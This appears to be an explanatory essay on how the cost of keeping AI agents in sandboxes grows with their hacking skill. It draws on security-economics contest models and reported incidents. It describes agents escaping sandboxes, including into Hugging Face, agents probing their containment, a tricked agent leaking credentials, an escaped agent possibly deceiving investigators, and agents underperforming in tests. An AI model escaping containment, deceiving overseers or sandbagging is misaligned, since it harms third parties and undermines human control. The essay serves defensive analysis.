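# How the cost of containing an AI agent rises with its hacking skill

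## What it means to contain an agent and to price the containment

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. Containment means technical limits on what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. The usual method is to run the agent in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes sandboxes as a way for evaluators to observe a model's behaviour and abilities without real-world harm. Sandboxing is much older than AI, but the program inside may now be good at finding flaws in software, including the sandbox's own.

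An agent escapes when it reaches systems outside its sandbox that nobody meant it to reach. The defender is whoever runs the agent and pays to keep it inside its limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, so the cost of preventing escapes is now a practical matter for AI companies. The problem is awkward because an agent's hacking skill tends to grow along with the skills that make it worth running.

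Containment differs from supervision, in which a person or another program judges each action. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its programming tool Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention the more they saw. An automatic reviewer now handles many of those decisions, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps. A boundary that keeps a file out of reach doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it works only if it has no flaw the agent can exploit.

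### Why agents get a computer and a connection

The main reason to let an agent execute code is that it can then test the programs it writes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's aim as giving each agent a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. Anthropic's products include both restricted and broad access. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files, so it can do little damage but also little work. Claude Code can access the user's own files, command line and network, because a coding agent is of limited use without them.

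Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that designers give a contained agent code execution from the start, so it doesn't have to break in. The sandbox is therefore the only defence against the agent, whereas an outside attacker would have to gain access before reaching it.

Agents also need network access, because most programs rely on packages that other people wrote and many tasks need documents from the web. OpenAI routed package requests through an internal service so that sandboxes would not contact public sites directly, but the July escape went through that service. Every such concession adds to the attack surface, meaning all the software and connections through which an agent could try to get out. For example, an outside researcher reported that files could leave Anthropic's Cowork product through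 an approved address that the product needs to work. Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use every function available there.

### Kinds of isolation

Sandboxes come in several strengths. A container packages an application with the software it needs and shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. NIST, the American standards body, classes it as operating-system virtualization. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, run by software called a hypervisor. Because of that extra operating system, it uses more memory and storage and takes longer to start, according to TechTarget's *containers (container-based virtualization or containerization)*. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped to the features it needs, which leaves less to attack; AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its Firecracker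 design "minimalist". A disconnected or "air-gapped" machine has no link to other networks, although TechTarget's *air gapping* also counts "logical" gaps, which rely on software for encryption and access rules.

In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe a traditional choice between virtual machines, which have strong security but high overhead, and containers, which have weaker security but minimal overhead. They built microVMs to avoid this tradeoff. Containers alone already look too weak for agents. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that treats hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum, with a container inside it as a further layer.

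All of these are hard to build. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020), a set of university course notes, gives the Java programming language's sandbox as a cautionary example, since it has had bugs for more than twenty years. Part of the difficulty is that the builder must block every operation the program doesn't need while still letting it work, and hardly anyone can say in advance which operations a general-purpose agent won't need.

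### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) set out the problem underlying agent containment, which is how to constrain an arbitrary program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. The paper's example is a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Techniques known at the time could stop the program from reading anything the customer had not granted, but not from passing the granted data to the program's owner, usually without any sign the customer would see.

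Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write and an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, are meant to carry information, but a dishonest owner could hide a few extra bits in them. Covert channels are side effects that were not designed for communication, such as the program's load on the machine. The program can vary this load while another program times the effect. As long as the effect is not zero, a suitable code will get the message through, if slowly.

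Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop all of this. Lampson dismissed that rule as "quite impractical", since even a request to the operating system for input or output can leak. A weaker rule lets the program call only programs that are themselves confined or trusted. The designer of the trusted part must then list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He added that enforcement might be expensive, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit its rate at less expense.

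The program in Lampson's confinement problem can only leak information. An agent can also act on whatever it reaches, and a skilled one can attack the trusted part of the system, which Lampson assumed would work correctly. Containing an agent is therefore harder, but the tradeoff is similar. Perfect confinement leaves a program able to do almost nothing, so a defender who wants a more useful one has to accept a tolerable level of failure.

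### What the defender pays

The defender's cost has five parts: building and running the sandbox, finding and fixing its flaws, monitoring the agent and recovering from incidents, the usefulness lost to restrictions, and the loss still expected despite these measures.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) puts some of these costs into a formal model. The defender spends on finding flaws before a compromise and on repair after one. The total cost is this spending plus the expected loss, which is the harm per unit of time multiplied by the expected duration of a compromise. It does not include lost usefulness. Separating the two kinds of spending makes sense, because a defender who repairs quickly can suffer intrusions and still lose little.

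For an AI company, the largest cost of containment may well be the work it delays or gives up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused a form of training on the latest models it intended to deploy while it tested and strengthened its research environments, "at significant cost and delays", but gives no figure. Containment also causes smaller losses in ordinary engineering. When Anthropic ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable, so the company moved part of the agent back out. The isolation also shut out the monitoring software that corporate customers use to watch their computers.

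Containment can also offset some of its own cost by reducing the need for supervision. After Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks the network by default, permission requests fell by 84%, since the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking.

### What an attacker pays

The standard breakdown of an attacker's costs comes from people who write exploits (working methods of using a flaw). In the conference talk *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, Dowd (2021), the director of research at L3Harris Trenchant, divides the cost into discovery (the time it takes to find a flaw), development (turning the flaw into something that works reliably) and maintenance (keeping it working as the target's software changes). Maintenance gets little attention, but Dowd thinks it is why stockpiles of exploits are largely a myth.

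Discovery and development both take very uneven amounts of time. Dowd gives the example of a new junior employee who set out around 2013 to break Google's Chrome browser. The employee found nothing for six months and then four flaws in two weeks. The first exploit strategy took two months, and each of the others took a week. In total, the first working exploit took about eight months and each later one about a week and a half, a difference of more than twentyfold.

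Isolation raises the cost of exploitation because an attacker facing several layers needs a flaw and an exploit for each. Dowd says isolation is the main reason this cost had risen dramatically, beyond what most attackers could afford, and expected the advantage to shift to defenders.

That forecast treated skilled human labour as the scarce input, an assumption that a contained agent undermines in at least two ways. An agent that needs to escape only once has little maintenance to do. A model may also have largely completed the long apprenticeship in the Chrome example during training, in which case every copy starts with the skill the employee had after eight months.

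### When containment is affordable

Containment is affordable when the agent's value, minus containment spending and the expected loss, exceeds the value of the next-best alternative. That alternative might be a weaker agent, the same agent with fewer tools, human staff, or waiting.

Suppose an agent is worth $10 million a year. Containing it costs $2 million, and there is still a 1% chance of an escape that would cost $300 million. The expected loss from an escape is $3 million, and subtracting both costs leaves $5 million. If a weaker agent would leave $6 million after its own costs, it is the better choice, even though the stronger one makes money. The table varies only the chance of an escape.

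| Yearly chance of the $300 million loss | Expected loss | Net value of the stronger agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | Stronger agent |
| 0.67% | $2 million | $6 million | Either |
| 1% | $3 million | $5 million | Weaker agent |
| 2.67% | $8 million | $0 | Weaker agent |

When the stronger agent's chance of escape is between 0.67% and 2.67%, it is profitable, but less so than the weaker agent. A defender who asks only whether the stronger agent is profitable will therefore run the wrong one. Spending more on containment can make the stronger agent the better choice, but another $1 million would have to cut its chance of escape from 1% to below 0.33%. If each such reduction is more expensive for a more skilled agent, the extra spending will stop being worthwhile sooner.

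This calculation depends on the probability of an escape, and escapes have been too few and too varied to estimate that reliably. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $300 million as equal to a certain loss of $3 million, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $300 million should not treat the two as equal. Finally, it counts only the defender's losses, although part of the damage in July 2026 fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the experiment.

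Even so, companies do make decisions this way. Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great. It also argues that the loss from not deploying agents grows as they take on the work of a person or a team, and that this strongly favors adoption as long as the products can be made safe. Both positions can be right because an agent's value and the cost of containing it rise together, and the decision depends on the difference between them. An affordable arrangement may still be unsafe. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, deterring an attack can cost the defender more than the loss it would prevent, and a rational defender then leaves some of the risk in place.

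### How a contained agent differs from an outside attacker

Security economists ordinarily assume an attacker with its own money and timetable. A contained agent has neither, because the defender sets its computing budget and working hours. Marchand and colleagues measured how much that control helps the defender on 18 escape tasks, each built around a known type of weakness they had planted. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Cutting the budget to a tenth therefore lowers the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, whatever the starting budget.

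Limiting an agent's budget is a fairly weak safeguard. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, and Claude Mythos Preview, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, solved every task at least once. The researchers also warn that an agent's failure at one budget does not prove that a flaw is out of its reach. Tight budgets also make agents less useful. OpenAI regards persistence as crucial for complex work, though it found that its model was more likely to probe its sandbox the longer it worked.

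A contained agent can be harder to deter than an outside attacker, who stops when the search costs more than the prize is worth. The agent searches on the defender's computers at the defender's expense, so it mostly loses time for its assigned task. If the task looks impossible, it loses nothing by spending that time on the search.

The defender can also test the sandbox in advance with the same model it has to contain, which is not possible with a foreign intelligence service. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security firm set a cyber-specialised OpenAI model against the virtual machine he would normally use for sandboxing. The model worked on its own for hours and escaped three times, the last two after he had updated the software. OpenAI is now adding such tests to its routine.

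A rehearsal finds flaws but does not fix them, and its results go out of date when a better model arrives. It also relies on a system that may not be honest. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the July escape relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, including one that had taken part in the escape. The investigators did not believe that it had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this.

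The largest difference is that the defender may be able to change what the agent is trying to do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was one of those investigators, and told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle" if more capable successors keep the same motives. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Much simpler measures already have an effect. In a test that OpenAI built after the escape, running the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It is very uncertain whether a drop of that size would carry over to the example above, but if it did, the expected loss would shrink from $3 million to $30,000 and the stronger agent would easily be the better choice.

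An agent with good motives can still do harm when someone else has bad ones. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request. The agent did as its user asked and sent confidential credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network the agent could reach would have stopped it.

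## How the defender's bill grows with the agent's skill in contest models

The $10 million example treated the chance of an escape as fixed. In practice, a defender pays to lower that chance, and the price depends on how good the agent is at finding flaws. Economists study such problems with contest models, in which two sides put in effort and each side's chance of winning depends on how much both put in. The numbers that go into these models are mostly invented, so the models are useful mainly for showing whether the defender's bill rises tenfold, rises a little, or stops rising when the agent becomes ten times more skilled.

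### A threat that does not react

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the model from which most later work starts. A firm stands to lose a certain sum if someone breaches its systems. Further spending lowers the initial probability that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

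The best amount to spend depends on how effectively spending reduces the chance of a breach. On the simplest curve studied, the breach probability equals the initial probability divided by 1 + αz, where z is the amount spent and α measures how effective each dollar is. With a possible loss of $400,000, an α of 0.00001 and an attack that is certain to succeed against an undefended system, the best amount is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. If the attack starts with a 50% chance of success, the best amount is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss of $200,000. For the two families of curves studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%.

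Their second family of curves includes an early case of a defender who gives up. Each dollar cuts the breach probability by a fixed proportion, but that proportion is tiny if the system is very easy to breach. With the same loss and the same α, spending pays only if the initial breach probability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it protection costs more than it saves.

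The 37% limit is a poor guide to containment. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* disproved the conjecture that it holds for every reasonable curve. In his counterexamples, a finite sum brings the breach probability to zero, and the best level of spending can approach 50% of the expected loss, or nearly 100% if a technical condition on the curve's smoothness is relaxed. Deterrence can also bring the breach probability to zero for a finite sum, because an attacker who stops trying cannot succeed. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses. Most importantly, they assume that the probability of an attack is fixed, whatever the firm does.

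### The price of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, replace the fixed threat with an attacker who weighs costs against gains. Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a breach is worth G. The chance of at least one success in y independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^y, and the attacker chooses y to maximise G times that chance, minus cy. If the defender lowers s to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when c is small relative to G, no number of attempts is profitable and the attacker makes none. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to that level the price of deterrence.

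Before that point, better defence can attract more attacks. An attacker needs few attempts to breach an undefended system and has no reason to attack a very strong one, so it works hardest against systems in between. Partial defence may therefore add little protection. In this model, the defender always spends enough to deter attack, a particular smaller amount, or nothing.

One of their examples sets both the loss and the gain at $100,000 and the cost of an attempt at $10,000, with spending that follows the second of the two older curves. Under their formulas, deterrence costs about $24,000 if each attempt starts with a 50% chance of success, and about $90,000 if it starts with a 79% chance. At roughly 80%, deterring the attacker starts to cost more than leaving the system alone, and the best outlay drops straight to zero. If the attacker made exactly one attempt whatever the defence, the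 defender should spend only about $18,000 at a 50% initial chance and $26,000 at 79% on the same curve. Most of the difference at 79% comes from having to discourage repeated attempts.

Ebel and Mitra do not vary the attacker's skill, but greater skill can be modeled as a lower cost per attempt. Starting again from a 50% chance per attempt, the price of deterrence rises from $24,000 to $57,000 and then to $90,000 as the cost of an attempt falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and then to $100. Each tenfold gain in skill thus adds about $33,000. At $10 per attempt, deterrence would cost $123,000, which is more than the defender stands to lose, so the defender spends nothing.

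On the simpler of the two older curves, every tenfold gain in skill multiplies the cost of deterrence by about ten, a much worse result for the defender. So how fast the cost grows depends at least as much on how quickly spending removes weaknesses as on the agent. For a sandbox, the relationship between spending and weaknesses is largely unknown.

### The race to find a flaw

Majumdar and Chavan model the search for flaws directly. Suppose the system contains one flaw that neither side knows about. The agent puts in search effort a and finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort, so it finds this one at rate ra. The defender finds and removes it at rate m. Both searches are memoryless: the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. The probability that the agent gets there first is then

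ra / (ra + m).

If the agent would need ten days on average and the defender thirty, the agent wins three times out of four.

Winning gives the agent a compromise that lasts 1/μ on average, where μ is the defender's recovery rate, and each unit of that time is worth v. The search costs c per unit of effort. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca.

Now consider a very small amount of effort. When a is close to zero, the probability of winning is roughly ra/m, so each unit of effort brings in vr/(mμ) and costs c. Further units bring in less, because the probability of winning cannot rise above one. If the first unit doesn't pay, none will. The agent's best choice is thus not to search at all when

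mμ ≥ vr/c.

If the defence is weaker than this, the agent adds effort until one more unit would yield exactly c. The chance of a compromise is then 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

The deterrence condition is the central result for containment. With repair speed fixed, the defence needed to deter the agent grows in proportion to r, so an agent that finds flaws twice as fast requires a defender who removes them twice as fast. Halving v or doubling c would also offset that increase. A contained agent may be hard to deter because it gives up little by searching, which makes c low. As c approaches zero, the defence needed grows without limit.

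### How much defence is worth buying

Being able to deter an agent is one thing, and wanting to pay for it is another. Let κ be the price of raising m by one unit. As m approaches the deterrence threshold, one more unit of m reduces the expected loss by Lc/(2vr), where L is the harm per unit of time. Deterrence is therefore worth buying only while

κ ≤ Lc/(2vr).

Skill hurts the defender twice here. A higher r means more units to buy, and it also makes the last unit worth less.

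In this numerical example, L is 100, the other fixed parameters (μ, κ, v, c and the baseline level of m) are 1, and only r changes. The results follow from a theorem in which Majumdar and Chavan hold repair speed fixed.

| Agent's skill (r) | Extra spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost | Total cost with no extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0% | 0 | 9 | 68 |
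| 50 | 49 | 0% | 0 | 49 | 86 |
| 100 | 24 | 50% | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| 400 | 5.25 | 87.5% | 87.5 | 92.75 | 95 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 98% | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Until the agent's skill reaches r = 50, the defender buys exactly enough defence to deter it. Beyond that, matching the agent costs more than it saves, so spending falls until the defender buys no extra defence at r = 2,500. Spending peaks at 49, almost half the loss of 100 from a compromise. In general, the peak is half that loss minus the value of the defence already in place, here 50 − 1.

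Security spending is a bad measure of safety under these conditions. The defender spends 9 whether the agent has r = 10 or r = 250, but is safe in the first case and has an 80% chance of a compromise in the second. A decline in suspicious activity could also accompany a rise in danger, because a very skilled agent searches less and wins more often. Its best search effort falls from 0.25 units at r = 100 to about 0.11 at r = 400 and 0.02 at r = 2,500.

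Unlike the spending, the total cost keeps rising with the agent's skill, towards 100, the whole loss. If the alternative is to run no agent, an agent is worth running only while its value exceeds this total cost. An agent worth 60 in the same units stops being worth running at about r = 64, when the defender is still spending heavily on security.

Spending declines gradually in the newer model but collapses at a single point in Ebel and Mitra's example. This is because each extra unit of defence in the newer model is worth no more than the one before it, so slightly less defence is never disastrous. In Ebel and Mitra's model, defence that falls just short of deterrence can be nearly worthless. It is hard to say which model is closer to a real sandbox, although a single unpatched hole can undo a great deal of other work, which is more like the older model.

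### Spending on faster repair

The table assumes that the defender can't speed up its recovery from a compromise. Majumdar and Chavan also solve the case in which it can pay both to find flaws faster and to recover faster. The defender then deters an agent most cheaply by splitting its spending between the two, because deterrence depends on the product of m and μ. The required spending grows with the square root of r. If a unit of recovery speed also costs 1, deterring an agent with r = 100 requires raising both rates from 1 to 10, at a cost of 18, compared with 99 for discovery alone.

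Even so, the defender has a better choice than 18. At r = 100, spending about 9.5, mostly on repair, leaves the same 50% chance of compromise as in the table, but the compromise lasts less than an eighth as long and the total cost falls from 74 to about 15. At r = 2,500 the total is about 18. It can't pass 19 however skilled the agent becomes, because even if a compromise is certain, the defender can pay 9 to raise μ to 10, which leaves an expected loss of 10.

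Majumdar and Chavan found the same pattern with different numbers. When they made attacks very cheap, the best defender spent all its extra money on repair. Its expected time under compromise was 0.30 units and its total cost was 4.10, compared with 0.79 units and 6.57 for a defender who could buy only discovery. They describe their parameters as illustrative and did not calibrate them to attack data.

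This ceiling on the bill holds only if harm builds up steadily over time. That is the case when an agent uses stolen computing power, which the defender can cut off, but an agent that copies a secret or destroys data can do irreversible harm in the first minute. For harm of that kind, the table is the better guide, and fast repair helps much less than the formula implies.

### When the same model tests the sandbox

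So far we have assumed that κ stays constant as the agent improves. This assumption is probably too pessimistic if the defender uses the same model to practice escapes, since a more skilled agent is also better at testing the containment.

Suppose the unit cost of discovery is inversely proportional to skill, so that κ = 10/r. At r = 10 this gives κ = 1, as in the table, and deterrence again costs 9. At r = 100 the defender needs about ten times as much discovery, but each unit costs a tenth as much, and the bill is 9.9. At r = 2,500 the bill is just under 10, so it has practically stopped growing. The condition for deterrence to be worthwhile also stops depending on r, which cancels from both sides of the inequality. With these numbers the defender would deter the agent at every level of skill, whereas before it began to retreat at r = 50. Majumdar and Chavan don't take this step, but it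 follows directly from their formulas.

A smaller reduction in κ still helps the defender a great deal. If a tenfold gain in skill cuts κ only to a fifth of its value, the cost of deterrence roughly doubles with each tenfold gain. From the same starting point, deterrence stays worth buying until r reaches about 2,100.

The defender's bill therefore depends mostly on how closely κ follows skill, and κ will probably lag because m counts flaws that the defender has removed, and finding a flaw is only the first step. Bono (2026) points out in *The Adversarial Discount* that companies that use AI to attack themselves must turn each discovery into a change that keeps the system running and compatible with everything else, while an attacker can use a discovery at once. If AI speeds up the search but people still test and install each repair, the price of m will stop falling once repair is the slow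 part, and measured repair costs will matter more than measured search costs. The defender must also contain the AI tester while it works, since it is itself a skilled agent.

### Skill that also weakens the defence

In the race to find a flaw, a better agent searches faster but leaves the defender's tools as good as they were. In Bono's model, the attacker's attacks become stronger and the existing defence also becomes less effective against them. For example, the attacker works on evasion if the defender is good at detection, or floods the defender with alerts if the defender is good at sorting them. The adversarial discount is the share of the defence's original effectiveness that such adaptation removes.

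The formula is simple when written in odds. The odds of a breach equal the baseline odds multiplied by

h / (1 + δds).

Here h is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1; d is the amount of defence; δ is how effective each unit of defence remains; and s is the defender's ability to notice and interpret warning signs. The risk stays at its baseline when the denominator of the fraction equals the numerator, which requires d = (h − 1)/(δs).

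If s = 1, an agent that doubles the strength of attack and leaves δ at 0.8 requires 1.25 units of defence. An agent that quadruples it and lowers δ to 0.5 requires 6. If δ had stayed at 0.8, the second agent would have required only 3.75, so the loss of effectiveness accounts for 2.25 of the 6 units. Halving the odds of a breach takes 3.75 units against the first agent and 14 against the second. For large h, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to h/δ.

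In Bono's model, a defender who minimises total cost accepts a breach probability that rises with the square root of h/δ, rather than holding the risk fixed. Between the two agents above, h/δ rises from 2.5 to 8, so the accepted risk grows by about 79%, for example from 10% to 18%. This retreat is slower than the one in the table.

More defence also gives the attacker more to gain from adapting, since there is more defence to erode. Bono shows that the contest still settles at a single outcome, rather than escalating endlessly, as long as the defence's effectiveness doesn't collapse too quickly. If adaptation erodes the defence only slightly, the attacker eventually gives up on AI attacks. If the erosion is severe, both sides keep spending heavily and the defender gets rather little for its money.

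It is uncertain how much of this applies to a contained agent. Bono's attacker chooses how much to invest in defeating a particular defence, but an agent in a sandbox may never have seen its monitor, and the defender can withhold the details. However, general skill at hiding activity could reduce δ without deliberate investment. The discount probably affects monitoring more than it affects the removal of flaws, since a truly fixed flaw stays fixed.

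### Many ways out

A useful sandbox has several connections to the outside, and an agent can attack each one. In his conservative case, Bono assumes that the defender has a fixed capacity for handling warning signs and must divide it among these attack surfaces. With ten surfaces that share nothing, each gets a tenth of the capacity. Keeping each surface at its baseline risk against the weaker agent then takes 12.5 units of defence, up from 1.25.

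Sharing signals between surfaces reverses most of this. If everything the defender learns at one surface helps equally at all the others, the defender's full capacity again applies to each surface, and the requirement returns to 1.25 whether there are ten surfaces or a thousand. Even partial sharing helps. With ten surfaces, the requirement falls from 12.5 to about 6.6 when a signal is only a tenth as useful elsewhere as where it arose, and to about 2.3 when it is half as useful.

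Extra connections add risk even with complete sharing, because sharing keeps the defence from thinning but doesn't reduce the number of surfaces. If each of ten independent surfaces has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is almost 10%. The thinning itself may be less severe than the conservative case suggests. If automated monitoring can cover another surface at little cost, as Bono allows, adding surfaces hardly thins the defence even without sharing.

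A complicated attack leaves traces at several surfaces, and a defender who can connect them will catch it more often. Bono finds that above a certain level of information sharing, the attacker does better with a simple attack on one surface. This helps the defender if simple attacks are weaker, but it helps much less if the sandbox has one connection where a single flaw is enough to escape.

Some patterns are visible only across many organisations. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies will share too little information because each pays for its own contribution while everyone benefits, and that they will spend too much on private defence because it partly diverts attackers to other companies. The argument about sharing applies to AI companies that run similar sandboxes, but the one about overspending mostly doesn't, because a contained agent can't choose to break out of a different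 company's sandbox.

### When better AI means using less of it

All of these models take the agent's job as given and cover only defence. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a firm chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Capability here means productive power, not hacking skill. It raises the security bill because firms tend to give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act, so a compromise does more damage.

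For each unit of AI in use, the best amount of defence is √(severity × capability) − 1, where severity measures how costly breaches are for that firm. This amount grows with the square root of capability, more slowly than the proportional growth in the race for a flaw. Total defence can still grow faster than the benefit. One example is a firm with a severity of 4 and an organisational readiness of 5, where readiness is the part of AI's usefulness that doesn't depend on capability.

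| Capability | Best amount of AI in use | Defence spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6 | 42 | 18 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm uses less AI and earns less, even though the AI is better. At 9, it earns what it did at 1 but spends five times as much on defence. It earns more than it did at 1 only when capability exceeds 9. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It arises only when breaches are costly enough, and it disappears if the firm can improve its AI without widening the AI's access. A sandbox can make that possible, as long as the AI can't escape it.

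### Agents that do not weigh costs

Deterrence depends on the agent comparing the likely gain from searching with the cost, and stopping if the gain is smaller. Ebel and Mitra leave irrational attackers for later work. Two experiments from 2026 give some reason to doubt that AI agents respond to costs as the models require.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Across the simulation, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated each report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

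*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a standard economic game in which four players decide over ten rounds how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When people could punish each other, their contributions in the last round rose by about twelve tokens. Among AI agents, the same option lowered contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens at every model scale tested.

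Neither experiment involved hacking, and punishment after the fact is different from a search that is unlikely to succeed. Anchor was also doing roughly what its profile asked. Still, the results suggest that an agent's response to deterrents depends on its training and instructions, so that a defender can't assume deterrence will work. An agent trained to persist may keep looking for a way out long after a calculating attacker would have stopped.

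The race formula still applies to an agent like this, but without the deterrence threshold there is no safe region at low r. Suppose the agent always puts in 0.25 units of effort and the other numbers from the main example stay the same. At r = 10 the best defender spends about 12 and still faces a 16% chance of compromise, whereas spending 9 would have completely deterred a calculating agent. At r = 100 it spends 24 and faces a 50% chance, the same as before. By r = 400 it spends nothing extra. Spending still rises, peaks and falls, but the peak is about a quarter of the loss and the defender stops spending extra at a much lower r.

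### Unknown skill and more than one flaw

In these models the defender knows r, v and c exactly, but a real defender has to estimate them, and the agent's skill may be the hardest to estimate because a test can miss abilities. Suppose the true value of r is 50 and the defender believes it is 25. It spends 24, which it believes is enough for full deterrence, but the actual chance of a compromise is 29%. Its total cost is about 53, compared with 49 if it had known the true value. The difference is small, so a defender watching only its average costs might not notice the mistake for a long time. The mistake matters far more if part of the harm falls on others, or if the defender could not survive the loss.

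Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could gain by spreading false estimates of what is at stake. An agent that performed below its ability in tests would have a similar effect, since the defender would buy too little protection. The models can't represent this, because in them both sides know the agent's skill.

Finally, the race covers only one flaw. If a sandbox has five independent flaws and each gives the agent the 50% chance from the middle of the table, the chance that at least one leads to a compromise is about 97%. If the sandbox instead has two separate layers and the agent must win a race at each to get out, its chance falls to 25%, assuming it searches just as hard at each layer. Real sandboxes have both multiple flaws and multiple layers. The defender's long-run bill also depends on whether the supply of flaws ever runs out. Majumdar and Chavan prove that it does, but only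 when the set of attacks is fixed and finite and repairs last.

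## Whether the bill peaks once flaws run out

A properly repaired flaw is gone for good, so if a sandbox contains a limited number of flaws, searching gradually uses them up. In the contest models, by contrast, the defender pays to search for flaws as long as the agent runs. If flaws do run out, the defender's bill could rise with the agent's skill for a while, peak, and then fall. Whether it does depends mainly on how often the defender finds the same flaws as the agent and how fast new ones appear.

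### One flaw against a million

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the classic argument that large software favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while the defender, who works for an army, has the source code, plenty of experts and 10 million hours a year.

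With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one roughly every 1,000 hours, so the attacker, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds one in the first year. The defender tests for 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but those results would take 100 million hours. The correction strengthens his point. At 10 million hours a year, the defender needs about 69 years for a 50% chance of having found any particular bug.

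Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as many hours to find a useful one, but the chance that the defender has already found it is still 1%. A single repair might remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into running software) rules out a common memory error. The part that security depends on could also be small enough to search thoroughly for bugs. He doubted that makers of commercial operating systems would keep that part small, because doing so would make work harder for application developers.

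The builder of a sandbox has more freedom to keep it small, which is the idea behind microVMs. If the code and the number of flaws both shrink to a hundredth of what they were, and the total hours of testing stay the same, there are 10,000 flaws and each turns up once in 10 million hours. An attacker still needs only about 1,000 hours to find a first flaw in the untested program. But the defender finds 63% of the flaws in one year and 95% in three, so the attacker's flaw is probably one the defender has already fixed.

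### Why more search helps the attacker first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model what happens when both sides search harder. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The expected number known only to the attacker is

A × (N − D) / N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. This is simply the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed.

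The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. One unit of effort finds one flaw. The last column is an addition to the original model and assumes that each side finds exactly the expected number of flaws.

| Effort on each side | Expected flaws known only to the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
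| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching mostly adds to the flaws the attacker can exploit. As effort rises, the defender eventually finds nearly everything, leaving the attacker little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can mass troops at a weak point until the defender has enough soldiers to fill the whole front. They treat better search tools as equivalent to more investment, so giving both sides a more skilled model also moves them down the table.

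The last column matters more for containment, because one flaw may be enough for an escape. Nearly all the safety therefore comes from finding the last flaw. Between effort 5 and effort 9, the expected number of flaws falls by almost two thirds, but the chance that the agent has at least one falls only from 99.6% to 90%.

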